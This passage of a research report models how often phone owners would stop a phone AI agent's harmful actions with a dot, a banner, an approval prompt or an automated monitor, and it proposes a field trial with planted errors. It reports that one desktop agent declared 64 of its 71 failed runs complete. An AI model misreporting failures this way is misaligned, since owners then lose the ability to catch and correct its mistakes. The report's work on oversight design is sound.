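The losses add up quickly. An owner with an 80% chance at every step would stop only 33% of harmful actions.

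No experiment has followed the same people through all five steps, so the estimate has to multiply figures from different groups. The result could be too low, because the few people who notice a small dot may be unusually careful and so more likely than others to act on it.

There is no figure to borrow for the last three steps, so the estimate assumes that half of the owners who notice a sign go on to stop the agent. This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it requires a success rate of about 79% at each step.

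In the table, "measured" figures come from phone agents, and "transferred" figures come from a different kind of sign or software.

| Input | Value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner is looking at the phone | 100% | 0% to 100% | Assumed |
| Owner notices a small dot | 5% | 2% to 11% | Transferred from Android's camera and microphone dot |
| Owner notices a labelled banner at first | 71% | 55% to 83% | Transferred from a camera and microphone pop-up |
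| Fall in the odds of noticing, per showing | 2.7% | 1.2% to 2.7% | Transferred from refusals of risky apps |
| Owner who notices also stops the agent | 50% | 25% to 75% | Assumed |
| A prompt appears before the harmful action | 100% | 0% to 100% | Assumed |
| Owner refuses a harmful prompt | 17% early, 5% late | 5% to 60% | Transferred from a coding agent and a simulated assistant |
| Agent's computing time before each action | 8.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds to tens of seconds | Measured |

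### A dot, a banner and a prompt

Suppose first that the only sign is a small dot and the owner is using the phone for something else. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, 5% of people identified hidden camera or microphone access from the dot. If the same share of owners notice a harmful action and half of them stop the agent, owners would stop 2.5% of harmful actions.

A sound might help, but perhaps not by much. In an experiment described in *Aware* (2016), malware took a photo while people browsed the web on a phone, and only 18% noticed the shutter sound. Replacing 5% with 18% raises the estimate to 9%.

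A conspicuous banner that says what the agent is doing should work much better at first. The closest design that anyone has tested is the red pop-up that named the app using the camera or microphone, which 27 of 38 people noticed (71%). Half of that is 36%. The open question is how long the advantage would last. If each showing lowered the odds of noticing by as much as it lowered the odds of refusing a risky app in the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues, then after 50 showings

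log-odds of noticing = ln(27/11) − 0.027 × 50 = −0.45

which is a probability of 39%, and the share of harmful actions that owners stop falls to 19%. The result depends a good deal on details of that experiment. If the owner has had a day's rest since the last showing, the model's recovery term raises 39% to 58%. If the banner's appearance keeps changing, so that the slower rate of decline applies, it is 57%.

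An approval prompt needs a different formula, because the agent waits for an answer:

P(stop) = P(prompt appears) × P(refuses | prompt appears)

Based on Anthropic's figures for dangerous commands, phone owners would refuse 17% of harmful actions early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The early figure probably suits phones better, because someone who gives an agent five tasks a day will rarely answer 50 prompts in one sitting. Both figures assume that a prompt always appears. If the software showed a prompt for only 80% of harmful actions, the figures would fall to 14% and 4%.

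| Control | Harmful actions stopped | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Small dot | 2.5% | 0.5% to 8% |
| Labelled banner, first showings | 36% | 14% to 62% |
| Labelled banner, after 50 showings | 19% | 6% to 42% |
| Approval prompt, early in a session | 17% | up to 60% |
| Approval prompt, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | unknown |

For the dot and the banner, the low end of each range combines the lowest values of both inputs, and the high end combines the highest. The true figure is therefore more likely to be near the middle, if the borrowed figures apply to agents at all. The 60% comes from Yan's simulated errands, in which refusing was the right response to more than a third of the prompts.

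The table can't establish that a banner works better than a prompt, although its figures seem to favor the banner. The people who saw the red pop-up knew that researchers would ask them about the camera and microphone, while the paid testers who saw the dangerous commands didn't know what the study was about. The banner's figure also depends on the assumption that half of those who notice will act. The testers' figure needs no such assumption because it measures whether they refused the command.

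### The time to press stop

The estimates for the dot and the banner also assume that the owner has enough time to react. Guerra and colleagues found that people who looked at Android's standard indicator during a quiz did so after 2.2 seconds on average. The owner then has to decide. About half of the Chrome users who turned back at a certificate warning took 3.5 seconds or less, and the participants in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each prompt. If opening the agent's progress view and pressing stop take another one or two seconds, the total is about 7 seconds for a quick owner and 12 for a slow one.

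These times come from three different groups doing different things, and nobody seems to have timed people stopping a phone agent.

There are better measurements of the agents. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PastForward*, ran a small AI model entirely on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, a recent high-end phone. In each step, the model took an average of 8.6 seconds to process the screen and select an action, and the app then took 2.5 seconds to respond. The full step lasted about 11 seconds, but the owner can't use the last 2.5 to prevent a tap, because the app responds only after the agent has tapped. If the first sign of trouble is on the screen when the step with the harmful tap begins, the owner has about 8.6 seconds to press stop, which is enough for the quick owner but not for the slow one.

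Other agents are slower or much faster. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports tens of seconds of computing per step for a model running on a phone, and only one or two seconds for taps and screen changes. In a run of the desktop agent *UI-Mate* (2026), the median step took 3.0 seconds, including 2.1 seconds for the model call. The fastest is *GUI-JEPA* (2026), a model that chooses actions in phone apps. It takes about 50 milliseconds per step on a server, excluding the time to read the screen and carry out the action.

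The table shows how many actions before the damage a visible sign must appear for the owner to stop the agent in time. A value of 1 means a sign just before the harmful action is early enough. The last row assumes the app takes one to two seconds to respond, as in *MobileExplorer*.

| Agent | Computing time per action | Quick owner (7 seconds) | Slow owner (12 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MobileExplorer*, on a phone | tens of seconds | 1 | 1 |
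| Park and colleagues, on a phone | 8.6 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| *UI-Mate*, on a desktop | 2.1 seconds | 3 | 5 |
| *GUI-JEPA*, on a server | 0.05 seconds | 5 to 8 | 7 to 13 |

An agent may need only two or three actions to change a delivery address, so even an alert owner would often be too late to stop the two faster agents. These measurements don't include Gemini. The time available also varies with the phone and the network. *WaitLens* (2026) reports that app screens take anywhere from less than a second to tens of seconds to load, so an owner can't know in advance how long they have.

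The time available to press stop will probably shrink. Park and colleagues' system made each agent step 1.63 to 2.36 times faster on phones and similar devices, which would cut an 11-second step to between 4.7 and 6.8 seconds. People have good reason to want faster agents, but each such improvement makes the stop button less useful. Approval prompts are unaffected, because the agent has to wait for an answer however fast it is.

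A designer could give owners time to press stop by making the agent pause before an action that is hard to undo. A visible 15-second countdown would be long enough for the slow owner in this calculation. It wouldn't help someone who wasn't looking, and nobody seems to have tested it on phones.

### Reasons to expect worse

The borrowed figures may be too high for phone agents, first because the owner expects the sign. In the camera experiments, the dot was a sign that something was wrong, since a music app had no reason to use the microphone while a person looked for a song. An agent's chip appears during every task, including those that go well, so an owner can see it, know what it means, and have no reason to open the progress view. If only one in ten of those who noticed the dot stopped the agent, the estimate for the dot would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%.

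An agent can also report success when it has failed. *CURA* (2026) examined a desktop agent that completed four out of five tasks. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming that the task was done, and it never declared that it had failed. An owner who relies on the agent's closing message would rarely learn that a task had failed.

Plausible mistakes take time to find. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they resolved the fault, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A grocery order is much simpler than a program, but few people will spend even one minute on a prompt about it. One of the 12 regular AI users the researchers had interviewed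 earlier rarely checked an agent's work as long as the result seemed fine.

Finally, the owner may be somewhere else or may have put the phone away, but the baseline assumes that the owner is always looking at it. If owners look at their phones for only a third of the time the agent is working, the estimates for the dot and the banner fall by two-thirds. A prompt would still be there when they came back, although they might then answer a batch of prompts in a hurry.

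Watching the agent doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the study by Tang and colleagues, eight of the 22 participants described switching between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something.

### Reasons to expect better

Owners have one clear advantage over the people in the camera experiments, because owners chose the task and know what they asked for. When Tang and colleagues had people use deceptive websites without an agent, 70% noticed and corrected an obvious mismatch, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. If 70% of the owners who noticed a banner went on to stop the agent, an estimated 50% of all owners would stop it at first and 27% after 50 showings. But those participants were doing the shopping themselves and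 had the cart in front of them, whereas an owner would first have to see the mismatch.

If the agent works in plain view, the moving screen is itself a sign, and a far bigger one than a dot. Suppose that an owner watches one task in five and can't fail to notice that the agent is working, but otherwise has only the dot. Half of the harmful actions would then end in a stop during the watched tasks, and 2.5% during the others:

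0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 12%

Most of this comes from tasks the owner watches, so how often owners watch could matter more than whether the dot is green or red. With Gemini, they would have to open the progress view to watch.

People also do better with requests that are rare and clear. In most published estimates, more people refuse Apple's tracking prompt than accept it, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants almost always examined what Operator had done when it asked for explicit confirmation, for example before placing an order. This suggests people pay attention to the final prompt in a purchase, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong address. The best figure for everyday errands is the 60% from Yan's study.

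The five steps also leave out what owners do before a task starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents. Besides watching agents and reviewing their work afterwards, the developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent. A phone owner could similarly allow deliveries only to a saved address. If the phone enforces that limit, it works even when nobody is watching. The interviews did not measure how much harm such precautions prevent.

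### How much each assumption matters

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others at their central values. The figures in the prompt column are for a prompt shown early in a session.

| Change | Dot | Banner at first | Banner after 50 showings | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 36% | 19% | 17% |
| One in ten who notice stop the agent | 0.5% | 7% | 4% | 17% |
| Plausible mistakes halve the share who act or refuse | 1.3% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
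| Owner looks at the phone a third of the time | 0.8% | 12% | 6% | 17% |
| Seven in ten who notice stop the agent | 3.5% | 50% | 27% | 17% |
| Owner watches one task in five | 12% | 38% | 26% | 17% |
| Prompts are rare and easy to judge | 2.5% | 36% | 19% | 60% |

We estimate that the dot would lead owners to stop fewer than 10% of harmful actions unless they were deliberately watching. This is the firmest result in the table because so few people notice the dot that the estimate stays low whatever we assume about the later steps. Even if everyone who noticed it stopped the agent in time, owners would stop 5% of harmful actions, or 11% at the top of the range.

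The estimates for the banner and the prompt are much less certain. Depending on the row, a banner that owners have already seen 50 times stops between 4% and 27% of harmful actions, and an early prompt stops between 9% and 60%. Someone could therefore defend or attack either design by choosing which row to cite.

### Designs the evidence favours

Of the three controls, an interruption before an irreversible step has the best support. In the online shopping experiment, a passive message protected almost nobody from phishing, while warnings that blocked the page protected between half and all of the people who saw them. The timing calculation also supports interruption, since a prompt is the only one of the three controls that gives a slow owner enough time. The evidence is strong that interrupting people works better than showing them a sign, but weaker that they will then read the prompt.

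Automated checks are well supported for coding agents, where Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers mostly approved. A phone check half as good would block about 44%, more than any of the central estimates for a human. Some support also comes from outside Anthropic, in *ReplayRCA* (2026), where five AI models took turns supervising other agents. The best two clearly prevented more damage than they caused, and four of the five rarely interfered with a run that was going well. The fifth raised a false alarm in 8 of 25 such runs, so the choice of model matters.

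An automated check can also warn earlier than a person could. *CURA* monitored its desktop agent's behavior instead of asking it for a report, and gave a median warning of 31 steps before a failed run ended. At three seconds a step, that would be about a minute and a half, far longer than the slow owner needs. However, the monitor predicted task failure rather than harm, and an agent that sends groceries to a stranger may complete every step smoothly. No published test seems to show how well an automated check would catch such an action on a phone.

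The evidence for using fewer prompts is moderate. People refused risky apps less often as warnings accumulated, and they refused dangerous commands less often late in a session, though part of that second difference may come from which testers reached 50 prompts. But people in Yan's study caught no more of the bad requests when software had filtered out most of the safe ones. Fewer prompts would certainly save the owner time, but it is less clear whether they would make the owner more careful.

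A distinct appearance also has moderate support, mostly from one three-week experiment with 102 students. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says of this research that slight changes in appearance help people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". That roughly matches the 21-percentage-point gap at the end of the three weeks, but the two groups started out level. The changes also weren't all slight, since half the designs were animated. An agent's maker should therefore expect a benefit that grows with use, but only if the design differs clearly from ordinary notifications.

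A phone could combine these measures, since they suit different parts of the problem. Software could block what it recognises as harmful, let routine steps through, and reserve a prompt that looks unlike any other for a new address, a new payee or a message to someone the owner has never contacted. If the software blocked 44% of harmful actions and owners refused 17% of the rest, together they would stop about 54%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and software tended to miss the same commands in Anthropic's experiment.

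### A trial with planted errors

A field trial could replace most of the borrowed and assumed figures. It would need people who already use a phone agent, doing their own shopping on their own phones. They would give the agent about two tasks a day for four weeks, so each person's sign would appear roughly 50 times.

At one point in the trial, the phone would show the agent making a mistake it hadn't made. As with Anthropic's planted command, only the display would change. For example, the phone could show the agent entering a stranger's address while the order actually went to the owner's home. If the owner approved the address or did nothing for a minute, a message would explain that the real address had never changed.

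The researchers would randomly assign each participant to a dot, a labelled banner or an approval prompt. Before the trial began, they would also randomly choose whether each participant's error appeared in the first few days or in the last week. They would report everyone who dropped out before their error was due.

Three signs and two times would make six groups. About 110 people in each, or 660 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 5%. Groups of that size would also be large enough to distinguish a late noticing rate of 39% from one of 58%, and so to test whether attention to a banner recovers between tasks. If the trial lost as large a share of its participants as the app-install experiment did (32 of 134), the researchers would have to recruit about 870 people. Even then, only two or three people in a group of 110 with the dot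 might press stop, so the researchers could confirm that the rate is low but not whether it is 1% or 5%.

Phone records could show whether the screen was on, which app was in front, whether the owner opened the progress view, and how many seconds passed before they pressed stop. A short survey could cover the steps that leave no record by asking what the agent had just been doing and whether anything had looked wrong. It should also appear after some ordinary tasks, so that its appearance doesn't reveal an error. Asking people how confident they are would help little, because the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were about equally confident whether or not they had caught the fault. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would be better, because on a five-point scale the programmers rated their thoroughness 4.1 on average when they caught a fault and 3.5 when they missed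 it.

Each participant should encounter only one planted error. Learning about it would probably make them more alert, as a visible failure seemed to do for the programmers, so a second error would be a poor test of ordinary use. Participants would also have to agree beforehand that the researchers would explain some details only at the end. This might make them a little suspicious, so the trial might overstate how often owners catch mistakes. The researchers should also count how often people stop or refuse harmless tasks, because someone who stopped every task would catch every planted error without getting any use from the agent.

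A small pilot could start sooner, without a working agent. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues' *Replication Package* provides the simulated apps from their phone experiment, with both the standard dot and the pop-up. Anyone with an Android phone can open them by scanning a code. Researchers could show participants the pop-up 50 times over several weeks and check whether the share who notice it falls from 71% towards 39%. This would test the most doubtful number in the banner estimate.
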